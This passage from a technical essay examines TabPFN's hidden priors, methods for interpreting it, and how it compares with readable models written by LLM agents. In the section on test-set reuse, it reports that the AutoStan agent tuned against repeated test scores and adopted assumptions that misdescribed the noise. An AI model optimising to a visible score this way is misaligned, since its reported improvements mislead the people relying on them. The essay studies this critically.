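TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a neural network that its developers train on artificial datasets and that users then apply to real ones without further training. For version 2, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, generated the artificial data from structural causal models. Such a model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable is a function of the variables that point to it, plus random noise. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company that develops TabPFN, describes the generator in five steps:

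1. Draw general settings at random, such as the numbers of rows and columns.
2. Draw a diagram at random, along with the noise for each variable.
3. Calculate the variables in order, starting with those that no arrow points to.
4. Choose some variables as inputs and one as the response.
5. Apply some final processing to the resulting table.

A very small diagram might have a hidden variable u, with x = u + noise and y = sin(2u) + noise. The dataset would contain x and y but not u. According to Zhang and colleagues, version 2 was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. The functions that generate them can be neural networks or decision trees, so a response may curve or jump.

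In each dataset, the training procedure hides some of the responses. The network receives the other rows, D, and gives a distribution q for each hidden response y at its input x. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = average of −log q(y | x, D)

This loss is the NLPD averaged over synthetic datasets. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is lowest when q equals the Bayesian predictive distribution, with the generator as the prior. The network therefore learns to approximate the average over theta without calculating a posterior for theta.

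On a real dataset, the network's weights stay fixed. The user supplies the training rows and the inputs of the new rows, and the network computes its predictions in one run, called a forward pass. In recent versions, the network summarises each column, compresses each row into a list of numbers, and compares the new rows with the training rows through attention, which takes weighted averages. For a numerical response, the output is a histogram with a probability for each of a fixed set of bins. By default, TabPFN combines eight such passes over rearranged copies of the data. Many users never see the histogram because the software returns only the mean unless they ask for more, as Mindful Modeler's *Regression should predict full distributions* points out.

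Prior Labs introduced the current version, TabPFN-3.5, in September (*TabPFN-3.5*, 2026). The company's *Changelog* (2026) lists no newer base model up to November.

| Version | Year | Rows | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million (classification only) |
| TabPFN-v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million for classification, 11 million for regression |
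| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million and 10 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million and 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million for both |

### Where the assumptions are

Most of TabPFN's assumptions are in the generator. For example, Prior Labs found that TabPFN-2.5 predicted rapid oscillations poorly, so it improved the functions that produce waves in the synthetic data for TabPFN-3. This is like changing the prior for omega, the frequency in AutoStan's model. In Stan, an analyst would edit one line and rerun the sampler. Prior Labs had to train a new network, and it trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens, the units of data that a transformer processes.

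The generator for TabPFN-3 also includes tasks whose test rows lie outside the range of the training rows, which lets the network continue some patterns beyond the data. To see how it does this, a user has to request predictions outside that range and judge them one by one. AutoStan's formula continues its wave forever, and a reader can see this in the code and judge whether it is plausible.

A complete description of TabPFN's generator would give only the assumptions made before seeing any data. To know how 500 observations of a wave with outliers update those assumptions, a reader would need a posterior over diagrams, functions and noise, which TabPFN doesn't calculate. A reader of AutoStan's model would be in a similar position if they had the prior for the outlier share but not the posterior.

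The published descriptions are also incomplete. The TabPFN-3.5 report describes the changes to the generator in one paragraph, without formulas. Prior Labs sells two stronger variants, Plus and Thinking, and keeps their implementation secret.

A network's predictions can depart from the prior it was trained on, so someone who has read the code that generates the training data can still be wrong about what the network will predict. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on coin flips, where each coin has its own unknown chance of heads. If all chances are equally plausible, the correct probability of another head is 4/5 after three heads in a row and 11/12 after ten. The network couldn't learn this because attention takes weighted averages, and the average of ten identical rows is the same as the average of three, so it had no way to count the rows. TabPFN-v2 gets around the problem by adding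 columns of random noise.

### The case for prior-fitted networks

Müller and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Prior Labs, expect PFNs to dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. MCMC needs a formula for the likelihood, whereas a PFN needs only a program that can generate datasets. Analysts can therefore use priors that MCMC could not handle, such as TabPFN's prior over causal diagrams. Averaging over models with different numbers of parameters normally takes special sampling methods, but it takes no extra work with a PFN because the generator can draw a different model for each dataset.

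PFNs are also much faster, since developers train them once and each new dataset then takes only a forward pass. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work in which PFNs were more than 200 times as fast as previous methods on small datasets, and more than 10,000 times as fast at extrapolating the learning curves of other machine-learning systems. Training on synthetic data also prevents any benchmark's test data from leaking into the training data.

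They also concede that PFNs "hide the latent from the user". The latent is the unobserved structure behind a dataset, such as a slope, a noise level or a causal diagram, which a conventional posterior describes. They add that it is less clear which data PFNs work well on than it is for other Bayesian methods.

They answer critics by saying that practitioners can put their knowledge into the generator, which they call "a different but valuable form of interpretability". This mainly helps the people who train the network. Someone who downloads TabPFN gets a network already trained on data from a generator meant for tables in general, and has no way to enter the fact that a particular instrument becomes noisier above 100 degrees.

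Müller and colleagues suggest that a future PFN could take a short program as an additional input, in which the user describes how the data might have arisen. The assumptions would then be readable in the program. Somebody would still have to test whether the network's predictions follow from the program, since the coin example shows that they might not.

### Querying the predictions

The easiest way to learn about a fitted TabPFN is to compute its predictions at many values of x. For data like Dürr's, the means of the predicted histograms would trace the curve, their widths would trace the spread, and the probability in bins far from the centre would give a rough estimate of the outlier share. These are counterparts of mu(x), sigma(x) and pi, but they come without formulas or credible intervals.

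With several inputs, Zhang and colleagues used accumulated local effects plots. For each input, the plot adds up the small changes in the prediction as that input increases, using only observations with nearby values. They also estimated linear coefficients from TabPFN-v2 on simulated data with 100 inputs and 500 observations, where the true coefficients were 1 for the relevant inputs and 0 for the rest. With moderate noise and five relevant inputs, the typical bias for the relevant coefficients was about 0.02, compared with 0.13 for LASSO, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. With 30 relevant inputs, it was 0.20, compared with 0.17 for LASSO. Accurate linear coefficients can thus be recovered from TabPFN's predictions, but Zhang and colleagues had to choose the linear form themselves.

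A single histogram doesn't show how much of the predictive variance, such as the 1.21 at x = 3 in Dürr's data, comes from noise and how much from ignorance. TabPFN also predicts each new row separately, so its output doesn't show whether an error at x = 3 would go with a similar error at x = 3.1, which is needed to compute a band for the whole curve.

Changing the data can separate the two. Suppose the user adds one invented observation at x = 3, two units above the predicted centre, and asks for a new prediction at the same x. Under Bayes' theorem, the new centre would be:

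| Source of the variance of 1.21 | Shift after one invented observation | Shift after ten |
|---|---|---|
| All noise, with the curve known | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 noise, 0.21 uncertainty about the curve | 0.35 | 1.35 |

A similar experiment would show how TabPFN treats outliers. The user could gradually move one training observation away from the curve and record how much it shifts the prediction. If the effect disappeared suddenly, TabPFN's behavior would resemble that of a model with a contamination mixture, and if it faded slowly, that of a model with Student-t noise.

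De Finetti's theorem recovers a model from its full set of predictions. PFNs give the theorem a practical use, because anyone can invent past observations and get the prediction in seconds. Users can examine TabPFN's assumptions this way, but the assumptions are spread over an unlimited number of queries, and each query shows only how the prediction responds to one change. The theorem also requires the predictions to be consistent with one another, and TabPFN's are only approximately consistent.

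### Feature attributions

Feature attributions divide a prediction among the inputs. The most common kind is the Shapley value. To compute it, we start from the average prediction and reveal one row's inputs one at a time, using values from other rows for the inputs not yet revealed. An input's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that input is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

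Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every subset of the inputs, or about a million subsets for 20 inputs. Approximations such as KernelSHAP use fewer subsets, but they are still slow for a PFN, which has to process the training data as well as the new row. TabPFN-3 can store the results of processing the training data and reuse them. Prior Labs reports that this makes computing Shapley values up to 120 times as fast, and that computing them for one row takes about 1.1 seconds with 200,000 training rows and 500 inputs.

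Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built the attributions into the network. Their ShapPFN calculates its score for each class as

score = base + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_F

where φ_j is the contribution of input j and F is the number of inputs. An additive formula doesn't guarantee that the contributions are Shapley values, so the training loss contains an extra term. It compares the sum of the contributions for a subset of inputs with the network's actual average score when the other inputs take values from random rows.

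On 14 datasets with few inputs, ShapPFN's contributions agreed closely with KernelSHAP's (R² of 0.96) and took an average of 0.06 seconds to compute, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Without the extra term in the loss, R² was only 0.18. ShapPFN and a small PFN with the same training but no attributions both had an average AUC of 0.848, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. TabPFN-v2 scored 0.872. Sena and Azevedo trained ShapPFN only on yes-or-no problems with two to five inputs and at most 200 rows, so the result is weak evidence about a network as large as TabPFN-3.5.

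An attribution measures how much each input contributes to a prediction, whereas a Stan program specifies a model of the data, including the noise. Dürr's data have only one input, so its Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. An attribution of the mean at x = 3 would be the same whether the noise is normal or heavy-tailed, and whether 0% or 6% of the observations are outliers, as long as the predicted mean is the same. An analyst could instead calculate Shapley values for the predicted spread. With several inputs, this would show which ones make the response more variable, but it still wouldn't separate noise from uncertainty about the curve.

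TabPFN-3 offers another kind of explanation for classification. Its last step is a weighted average of the training rows' labels, and the weights show which rows contributed most to that average. If the rows are patients, a doctor could look up the ones with the largest weights and judge whether they really resemble the new patient. Regression has no such step. Earlier layers mix information from all the training rows in both tasks, so even the classification weights don't show the full influence of any one row.

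### Looking inside the network

If TabPFN represents something like a slope internally, it might be possible to read the slope from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) tested this on TabPFN-v2 with probes, which are small models, often just linear formulas, trained to predict a known quantity from the activations.

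Researchers generated datasets in which z = αx + βy, with different coefficients α and β in each. In one experiment, they fitted TabPFN separately to each dataset and trained a probe to predict the coefficients from its activations. The probe did poorly even on its training examples. In another, they joined the datasets into a single table, added an input identifying each row's pair of coefficients, and fitted TabPFN once. The probe could then recover the coefficients accurately from about the sixth layer until just before the last.

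Gupta and colleagues think the probe in the second experiment probably relied on signs of which group a row belonged to, rather than on coefficients that TabPFN had calculated and stored. The extra input makes the group information available to the network, and a probe that can recognise the group can look up its coefficients. The probe's failure across separate fits suggests that TabPFN doesn't store slopes in a common format.

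This matters in practice because training a probe requires examples with known answers. A user with one real dataset doesn't know its coefficients and would need a probe trained on other datasets, which is the case where the probes failed.

Gupta and colleagues had more success with the steps of a calculation. For z = a × b + c, a probe could read the product a × b from the middle layers. In the simple problems they tried, probes could read the final answer from the fifth layer, but the network's output step produced it only from about the eighth. Linear probes did better than more complicated ones, which they take as evidence that the network stores the information in a simple form.

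None of the probes tested for a noise level, a tail shape or an outlier share, so it is unknown whether TabPFN represents them. The results also may not apply to current versions, because TabPFN-3 replaced the version 2 architecture with one that compresses each row before comparing rows.

### A posterior from TabPFN's own predictions

Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *TabMGP*, recover something closer to a conventional posterior. If an analyst had unlimited data, a quantity such as the slope of the best-fitting line would be known exactly. Uncertainty about the slope is therefore uncertainty about the observations that are still missing, and TabPFN can supply plausible values for those. To get one posterior draw from n observations:

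1. Pick an x at random from the rows so far.
2. Ask TabPFN for the distribution of y at that x, given all the rows so far.
3. Draw a y from the distribution and add the new row to the data.
4. Repeat until there are enough rows, typically 500 new ones.
5. Calculate the chosen summary, such as the slope, from the real and invented rows together.

Each repetition of the whole procedure generates different rows and gives a different slope. The middle 90% of the slopes is a 90% credible interval. If the predictions came from an exact Bayesian model and the summary were that model's parameter, the procedure would reproduce the ordinary posterior.

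The usual theory requires the predictions to form a martingale. Suppose TabPFN gives a 30% probability to a response above 5. After one invented row the probability may rise or fall, but its average over all the rows TabPFN could have invented should still be 30%. PFNs don't meet this condition exactly. In a small test by Müller and colleagues, the predicted standard deviation tended to shrink over the first few invented rows before settling. Ng and colleagues found that TabPFN also appears to violate a weaker condition, so they have no proof that the method works. They recommend checking that the summary stops drifting as rows accumulate. In the slowest cases, the summary took up to 1,000 new rows to stabilize.

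They tested the method on 30 problems, with 100 datasets for each, and counted how often a joint 95% credible set for all the coefficients contained the true values. For the real data, they treated the coefficients from the full dataset as the truth and gave the method small samples from it. The table compares TabMGP with a standard normal approximation centred on the best-fitting coefficients:

| Problems | Number | TabMGP: problems with at least 95% coverage | TabMGP: lowest coverage | Normal approximation: problems with at least 95% coverage | Normal approximation: lowest coverage |
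|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, simulated | 7 | 7 | 99% | 7 | 98% |
| Linear, real data | 9 | 7 | 90% | 9 | 98% |
| Logistic, simulated | 4 | 0 | 78% | 4 | 96% |
| Logistic, real data | 10 | 8 | 87% | 7 | 88% |

The normal approximation reached the target in 27 of the 30 problems, and TabMGP in 22. TabMGP was more precise, with a smaller total posterior variance in 28 problems, often less than half that of the normal approximation. Its sets for the simulated linear problems were still wider than necessary, containing the truth in 99 to 100% of cases. Those datasets had only 20 observed rows, so about 96% of the rows behind each draw were generated by TabMGP.

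A third method, which Ng and colleagues call Bayes, reached 95% in only 14 problems and fell to 9% in one. This is weak evidence against ordinary Bayesian models, because the method's prior is the normal approximation from the same data, which means it uses the data twice. In the simulated linear problems, this halves the variance, as expected.

The method is also slow. A draw took about 200 seconds for a numerical response, so 1,000 draws run one after another would take more than two days, though they can run in parallel. MCMC took under a minute for the simple models in the comparison.

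TabMGP gives a posterior for a summary the user has chosen, but it doesn't show whether that summary is sensible. An interval for the slope of the best line through Dürr's wave could be accurate but almost useless. A user could instead choose the parameters of a contamination mixture and get an interval for pi, although Ng and colleagues tested only linear and logistic summaries. The user would then have supplied the mixture formula, and TabPFN only the uncertainty. One advantage is that the interval describes the best-fitting value of pi without requiring the mixture to be true, whereas a Stan posterior is conditional on the whole program.

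### Detecting when a PFN is out of its depth

A user who can't inspect a model's assumptions might settle for a warning when those assumptions fail. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents such a warning for classification. PFN training usually draws the visible and hidden rows of a dataset from the same process, so accuracy can fall without warning when new cases differ from the training data, as when a hospital starts admitting different patients.

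The CALD method needs labelled examples from familiar conditions, called anchors, and a batch of new, unlabelled cases. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to classify the anchors correctly and also make predictions on the new batch that contradict its original ones. If the batch is familiar, the original predictions are confident, and contradicting them makes the anchors harder to classify. This conflict is weaker for an unfamiliar batch, so the error on the anchors drops further. An unusually low anchor error therefore indicates that the batch is unfamiliar.

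To decide what counts as unusually low, the user first runs the procedure on K batches from familiar conditions. If the alarm threshold is set at the lowest 5% of those results, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/(K + 1), or 6% with 99 batches. This guarantee holds only if the settings are fixed in advance. In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting, the learning rate, partly using batches they knew were shifted, so the guarantee doesn't cover that comparison.

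On 14 datasets, with both TabPFN and a similar network called TabICL, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on shifts that reduced accuracy, and it was much less likely to flag harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor error falls when the shift is severe enough, but the shifts in all ten datasets they checked were too mild for the proof to apply. When they measured the conflict directly, it behaved as predicted in nine of the ten.

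CALD compares new cases with the user's own training data, so it can't detect when the whole dataset, training rows included, is unlike anything the generator produces. An alarm also doesn't identify what has gone wrong, whereas a failed posterior predictive check on the outliers in AutoStan's model would point the analyst to the outlier distribution.

### Training a network to write the model

In *Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)*, the writer Gwern proposes the more radical solution of training a network to output Stan code instead of predictions. The idea relies on Bayesian programs being able to generate data as well as fit them. Someone would collect many Stan programs, draw parameter values from each program's priors, simulate datasets, and train a language model to infer the program from the data. Simulation takes little compute, so the supply of training examples would be almost unlimited.

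Several programs may fit the same data, and the network could be run repeatedly to produce a sample of them. Ideally, program M would appear with probability

q(M | D) ∝ p(D | M) P(M)

where p(D | M) is the evidence from the previous section and P(M) is the program's share of the training collection. The output would be an approximate posterior over readable models, which is what TabPFN hides and what a single AutoStan run doesn't attempt.

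The proposal has some familiar problems. Different programs can imply nearly the same data, as with normal noise and Student-t noise with many degrees of freedom. A network trained to reproduce the exact code would be penalised for choosing an equivalent program, so Gwern suggests rewarding it for how well the program explains the data. Many published programs also have priors so vague that they simulate absurdly scattered datasets, and the network would learn to associate those programs with data that nobody collects. Gwern suggests narrowing the priors or discarding the worst simulations. Finally, the prior over models would consist of the kinds of program that people tend to write, so it could omit unusual processes.

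Gwern describes no working system. If somebody built one, its programs would be easier to check than TabPFN's predictions, because an analyst could fit each program by MCMC and compare it with the real data. The same network might also help a user interpret a black box, by taking the black box's predictions and returning a readable program. Gwern accepts that the program might not describe how the black box works, but argues that if it predicts well, the user can switch to it. Rudin used the same reasoning against after-the-fact explanations, and it applies only if the program is accurate enough to replace the black box.

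## Does a readable model predict worse than a black box?

A readable program can replace a black box only if it predicts about as well. The most direct test is Dürr's comparison of AutoStan with TabPFN, in which the two performed almost equally well. Other studies cover many more datasets, but they either leave out TabPFN or compare it with models not written by an agent.

### Two scores and a small difference

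Dürr gave both methods the same training data, with a wave, changing noise and about 6% outliers. He then scored them by NLPD on the same test points:

| | 500 training points, 200 test points | 68 training points, 30 test points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoStan | 1.2256 | 1.1244 |
| TabPFN | 1.2501 | 1.1202 |
| True mean and noise functions | 1.1442 | 0.9443 |
| AutoStan's lead over TabPFN | 0.0245 | −0.0042 |

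On the larger dataset, AutoStan assigned about 2.5% higher density to a typical test point. Dürr calls this a slight advantage and calls the result on the smaller dataset a tie, but he gives no standard error for either difference.

A rough calculation supports his caution. If a normal predictive distribution is correct, the negative log density has a standard deviation of √(1/2), or about 0.7, across test points. A score averaged over N points therefore has a standard error of about 0.7/√N, which is 0.05 for 200 points and 0.13 for 30.

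The difference between two methods' scores can be more precise than either score alone, because an unusual test point raises both. Suppose two normal predictions have the same centre, but one is correct and the other is 20% too wide. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.015 with 200 test points and 0.04 with 30. The standard error would be larger if the predictions also disagreed about the curve. AutoStan's lead of 0.0245 is less than twice either standard error. Dürr generated the data himself, so he could have made 10,000 new test points, which would reduce the standard error in this example to 0.002.

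*ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive distributions, points out that different proper scores rank the same models differently, so models that tie on NLPD may not tie on another score.

Dürr also used an old version of TabPFN, 2.2.1. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first among 52 methods on *ScoringBench* and beats the best method that isn't a tabular foundation model on 91% of data splits. AutoStan's near tie with version 2.2.1 is weak evidence about how it would compare with TabPFN-3.5.

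### The cost of a correct outlier share

Because the test set has no outliers, learning the correct 6% outlier share worsens a model's score by about 0.062. This accounts for most of the gap between AutoStan and the true functions on the larger dataset, leaving only about 0.02 for errors in the curve and the spread.

On such a test set, a model can score better with a false assumption than with a true one. If Dürr's agent had fixed pi at 1%, the model would have misdescribed the training data, but its score would have improved by about 0.05, twice AutoStan's lead over TabPFN.

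The clean test set may have influenced the search at attempt 9, when the agent fixed the outlier standard deviation at 10. Pi fell from about 10% to about 6%, and NLPD fell by 0.031. On clean points, the change in pi alone could lower NLPD by as much as log(0.94/0.90), or 0.043, so the improvement is not evidence that a standard deviation of 10 describes the outliers well. Attempt 9 also put AutoStan ahead of TabPFN, which attempt 8 had not done with its score of 1.264.

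With outliers in the test set, the ranking could have gone either way. For one point 12.5 units from the curve, minus the log density would be about:

- 313 for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no outlier share
- 6.8 for AutoStan's mixture
- 5.1 for a model that puts the outliers evenly between 10 and 15 units from the curve, on both sides

If 6% of test points were outliers, the difference of 1.7 between the last two would average 0.10 per test point, four times AutoStan's lead. TabPFN's histogram can take any shape, so it might have put more probability where the outliers lie, but a test set without outliers can't show whether it did.

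### TabPFN's wide intervals

Dürr attributes TabPFN's higher NLPD on the larger dataset to outliers in the training data. TabPFN followed the curve accurately, but its 90% intervals were too wide at every x. He says the outliers inflated its predicted spread, whereas AutoStan's mixture modeled them separately from the ordinary noise.

Some of that extra width is correct. Someone who knew the true curve, noise and outlier share would still put about 3% of the probability far above the curve and 3% far below it. Their 90% interval, with 5% left on each side, would have to reach 2.03 standard deviations from the curve, compared with 1.64 if there were no outliers. It would be 23% wider than an interval for clean data and would contain about 96% of the clean test points.

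The scores suggest that TabPFN's predictions were even wider than this. Its NLPD was 0.106 higher than that of the true functions. If TabPFN also gave outliers a 6% share, that would explain 0.062 of the difference. The remaining 0.044 is about how much NLPD rises when a normal prediction is 25% too wide, though errors in the curve could account for part of it.

Dürr's method of calculating TabPFN's density is unlikely to explain the difference. NLPD requires a density at the observed response, but TabPFN returns a probability for each bin of a histogram. Dürr took the probability of falling within 0.02 of the observed response and divided it by 0.04, the width of that interval. He didn't use TabPFN's built-in density function because it returns unnormalised bin probabilities.

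Averaging over such a narrow window hardly changes the density, even where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3. The bins also blur the distribution, but if they were 0.1 units wide, they would add only about 0.005 to the score in that region.

### Fifteen looks at the test set

On the larger dataset, AutoStan's agent received 15 test scores and kept the model with the lowest one, while TabPFN had one attempt. Choosing the lowest of several scores favours models that score well by chance. If 14 equally good models had scores that differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the one with the lowest score would look about 0.009 better than it is, which is a third of AutoStan's lead.

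Dürr acknowledges this problem. On his dataset of 20 groups with 40 training observations each, the agent's final model scored slightly better than the true distribution, which would be impossible with unlimited test data. The agent's first model was already 0.0003 better than the true distribution, so tuning isn't the only cause.

Some of the later changes made the model's description of the noise less accurate. Every group has normal noise of the same size, but the agent gave each group its own noise level, which lowered NLPD by 0.0010, and replaced normal noise with Student-t noise, which lowered it by 0.0007. The agent later tested the Student-t assumption by removing it, and NLPD rose by 0.0020. Dürr describes this as confirmation that the assumption helped, but the check used the same 200 test points on which the assumption had first lowered NLPD.

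Dürr suggests using cross-validation or changing the test set from time to time. When there is no test set, he recommends a leave-one-out score calculated from the training data. In the outlier example, this score would not have penalized a correct outlier share, because the training data contain the outliers. An agent could still overfit this score by tuning against it many times.

### ADR on simulated data

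Tedesco and Finazzi's ADR agents never receive test scores, so this kind of overfitting doesn't affect their results. In the simulation where one curve divides into two, the error is the average distance between the predicted and true quantiles. The table gives the mean over 100 datasets:

| Method | 250 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| ADR with Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
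| CPFN, a neural network | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| Spline quantile regression | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.125 | 0.072 |
| ADR with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.151 | 0.079 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.292 | 0.293 |

The standard errors for the top two methods are between 0.001 and 0.003. Opus's lead over CPFN could therefore be due to chance with 250 observations but not with 1,000. The problem suits ADR because a short program can express the true distribution exactly.

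Readable programs from Sonnet, the smaller agent, predicted worse than standard methods, partly because Sonnet often missed the division into two curves. With 250 observations, its median error was 0.181 when it returned a single distribution and 0.103 when it returned a mixture. Opus's median error was 0.073.

On the ring-and-clusters data, Opus's first program had an error of 0.193, compared with 0.278 for CPFN and 0.789 for Sonnet's program. But Opus's average error over five runs was 0.342, worse than CPFN's, because one run failed badly, and someone who runs the agent only once could get a result like that.

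### ADR on real data

Tedesco and Finazzi also tested Opus on 12 public datasets from the UCI repository. They divided each dataset into five blocks and predicted each block from the other four. The scores are average minus log densities, so lower is better, and they can be negative:

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | ADR | Best of the 11 other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 103 | 9 | 0.95 | 2.23 (mixture density network) |
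| Localization | 107 | 5 | −1.05 | −0.95 (LinCDE) |
| Forest fires | 517 | 12 | 2.90 | 2.53 (CPFN) |
| Synchronous | 557 | 4 | −4.22 | −4.48 (CPFN) |
| Toxicity | 908 | 6 | 1.19 | 1.23 (normalizing flow) |
| Thermography | 1,003 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.52 (normalizing flow) |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 3.11 | 2.97 (mixture density network) |
| SML2010 | 2,764 | 20 | 2.59 | 1.61 (kernel density estimation) |
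| Support2 | 9,105 | 26 | 0.19 | 0.29 (CDTree) |
| Energy | 9,568 | 4 | 2.77 | 2.47 (kernel density estimation) |
| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 16 | −4.66 | −5.61 (CPFN) |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 3.67 | 3.33 (mixture density network) |

Mixture density networks, normalizing flows and CPFN are neural networks. LinCDE uses boosted trees, and CDTree is a single tree with a histogram in each leaf.

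ADR had the best score on five datasets, while at least one other method predicted better than ADR's program on seven. ADR also had the best average rank among the 12 methods, at 2.08. The mixture density network was next at 3.17, and ADR beat it on nine datasets.

ADR did better on small datasets. Four of its five wins came on datasets with about 1,000 rows or fewer, and it won on only one of the four with more than 9,000. A large dataset can reveal more detail than a short program can express. However, the median program used about 50 of the 80 allowed numerical constants, so the limit on constants probably isn't the whole explanation.

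The comparison has other weaknesses. Tedesco and Finazzi took the other methods' scores from earlier studies instead of refitting those methods. The datasets are also public, so Opus may have seen them in training.

To rule out that kind of familiarity, they collected a new dataset of 1,000 random English Wikipedia articles on October 23, 2026. The responses are each article's page views over the previous 30 days and edits over the previous 12 months. Both periods ended after Opus's training cutoff. The six inputs include the article's age, size and number of links, and the agent saw only unlabelled columns of numbers.

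ADR scored 2.495, compared with 2.739 for kernel density estimation and 3.030 for CPFN, and was best on all five blocks. It was compared only with those two methods, not with the mixture density network or the normalizing flow, which came second and third on the UCI data.

Tedesco and Finazzi didn't compare ADR with TabPFN or any other tabular foundation model in these studies. Their results show that readable programs can compete with neural networks trained separately on each dataset, but not how the programs compare with networks pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets.

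### Calibration of the black boxes

A predictive distribution is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% intervals contain about 90% of new responses. Tabular foundation models do well on this measure. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on 81 regression datasets, using at most 10,000 rows from each, half for training and half for testing. The models' 90% intervals generally contained close to 90% of the test responses.

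All seven also ranked ahead of three established methods on each calibration measure and on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the observed response. One of those methods, BART, is a Bayesian model that adds up many decision trees. Its intervals were much wider and contained more than 90% of responses. TabPFN-3.5 had the best average rank for CRPS, and another network, Causilo, had the best for calibration.

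Prediction intervals can have good coverage overall but poor coverage in some regions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 for 80% of observations and 1.1 for the rest. An interval of ±0.80 around the true curve contains 90% of all responses, but 99% of those in the low-noise region and only 53% of those in the high-noise region. AutoStan's variance function is meant to prevent this.

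Zhao and colleagues looked for such gaps by measuring coverage in a slab of the input space chosen as a difficult case. Every method had lower coverage there than overall, but the drop was small for TabPFN-3.5. They caution that good coverage in one slab doesn't guarantee good coverage everywhere.

They also found that accurate point predictions were not a reliable sign of good calibration, and that coverage errors were hard to predict from a dataset's visible properties. Users therefore have to check coverage on their own held-out data. Users of agent-written models have to do the same, since Dürr reports no coverage for AutoStan.

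An older version of TabPFN, version 2, did well in a smaller test on five real datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained 95.2% of responses on average, compared with 93.8% for Gaussian processes. Its CRPS, where lower is better, was 0.212, compared with 0.257.

### When the stated assumption fits

Explicit assumptions can improve predictions a great deal when they are right. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes that assumed a smooth function through a default kernel. They used six test functions with 4 to 40 inputs and scored 95% intervals by their width plus a penalty for each response that fell outside. The table shows results for two of the functions, with 10 inputs and little noise; lower is better:

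| Function and training points | Gaussian process | TabPFN-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Griewank, 100 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Griewank, 400 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Rosenbrock, 100 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| Rosenbrock, 400 | 1.59 | 0.50 |

The Gaussian process's kernel suited the Griewank function, and TabPFN was far behind even with 400 points. The kernel didn't suit the Rosenbrock function, where TabPFN improved much more with additional data. Across all the settings, each method had the better interval score about half the time. On two real datasets, TabPFN predicted aircraft elevator data better, and the Gaussian process did better on Pumadyn, a robot-arm benchmark.

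An explicit assumption is also easier to fix. When Johnson and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a kernel with one more adjustable parameter, it improved substantially on the Rosenbrock function, while changing TabPFN's settings made no meaningful difference.

TabPFN's hidden assumptions can fail in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues simulated a straight-line relationship with 100 inputs, all with a coefficient of 1. TabPFN-v2 predicted much worse than ordinary least squares, and more data didn't help. They suspect such datasets are rare in TabPFN's synthetic training data, but they couldn't check because that data is proprietary. When only a few of the 100 inputs mattered, TabPFN usually predicted better than LASSO, even though LASSO assumes that kind of relationship.

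### Where readability has cost accuracy

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in much more than readability. ADR and a neural network differ in who chose the model and how it was fitted, so a gap between their scores isn't necessarily due to the use of a short formula. Lloyd and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect when they compared the readable and unrestricted versions of the Automatic Statistician's search, but the results were too similar to establish that the readable version predicts worse.

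*From Data to Program* (Klüttermann, Ding and Akoglu, 2026) compares explicit programs with TabPFN on a different task, density estimation. It introduces PRODiGI, a newer network that reads a dataset and returns a program that could have generated it, much as Gwern proposed. The program is a Gaussian mixture, a structural causal model or a copula model, which describes each variable separately and then how the variables depend on one another. After tuning the program's parameters to the data, PRODiGI estimated densities more accurately than existing pretrained models, including TabPFN.

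This is evidence that explicit programs can be accurate, but it doesn't settle the question for regression. PRODiGI models all the variables jointly, whereas TabPFN mainly predicts one variable from the others. PRODiGI's programs can also be too long to read. A mixture of 10 components in 50 dimensions has about 1,000 numbers, far more than ADR's limit of 80.

So far, readable models have not generally predicted worse than black boxes when the data have few inputs and a short formula can describe them. They have predicted worse on several of the larger UCI datasets, when a weaker agent built them, and when an explicit assumption was wrong. It is still unclear whether agent-written models can match TabPFN-3.5 on ordinary tables. Tedesco and Finazzi have published their data and scoring scripts, so anyone could run TabPFN-3.5 on the same 12 datasets.

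## Does being able to read a model help anyone find its errors?

When a readable model and a black box predict about equally well, the main reason to prefer the readable one is that people can check it. Dürr argues that because AutoStan produces code, a human reviewer "can always verify" whether an improvement reflects real insight or adaptation to the test set. But the reviewer also has to understand the code and notice what is wrong with it, and AutoStan doesn't guarantee that either will happen.

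The expert-written radon model in posteriordb treats the floor code 9 as a real floor number. The formula looks reasonable, so a reader would have to check the data as well to find the mistake.

### Vehtari's objection

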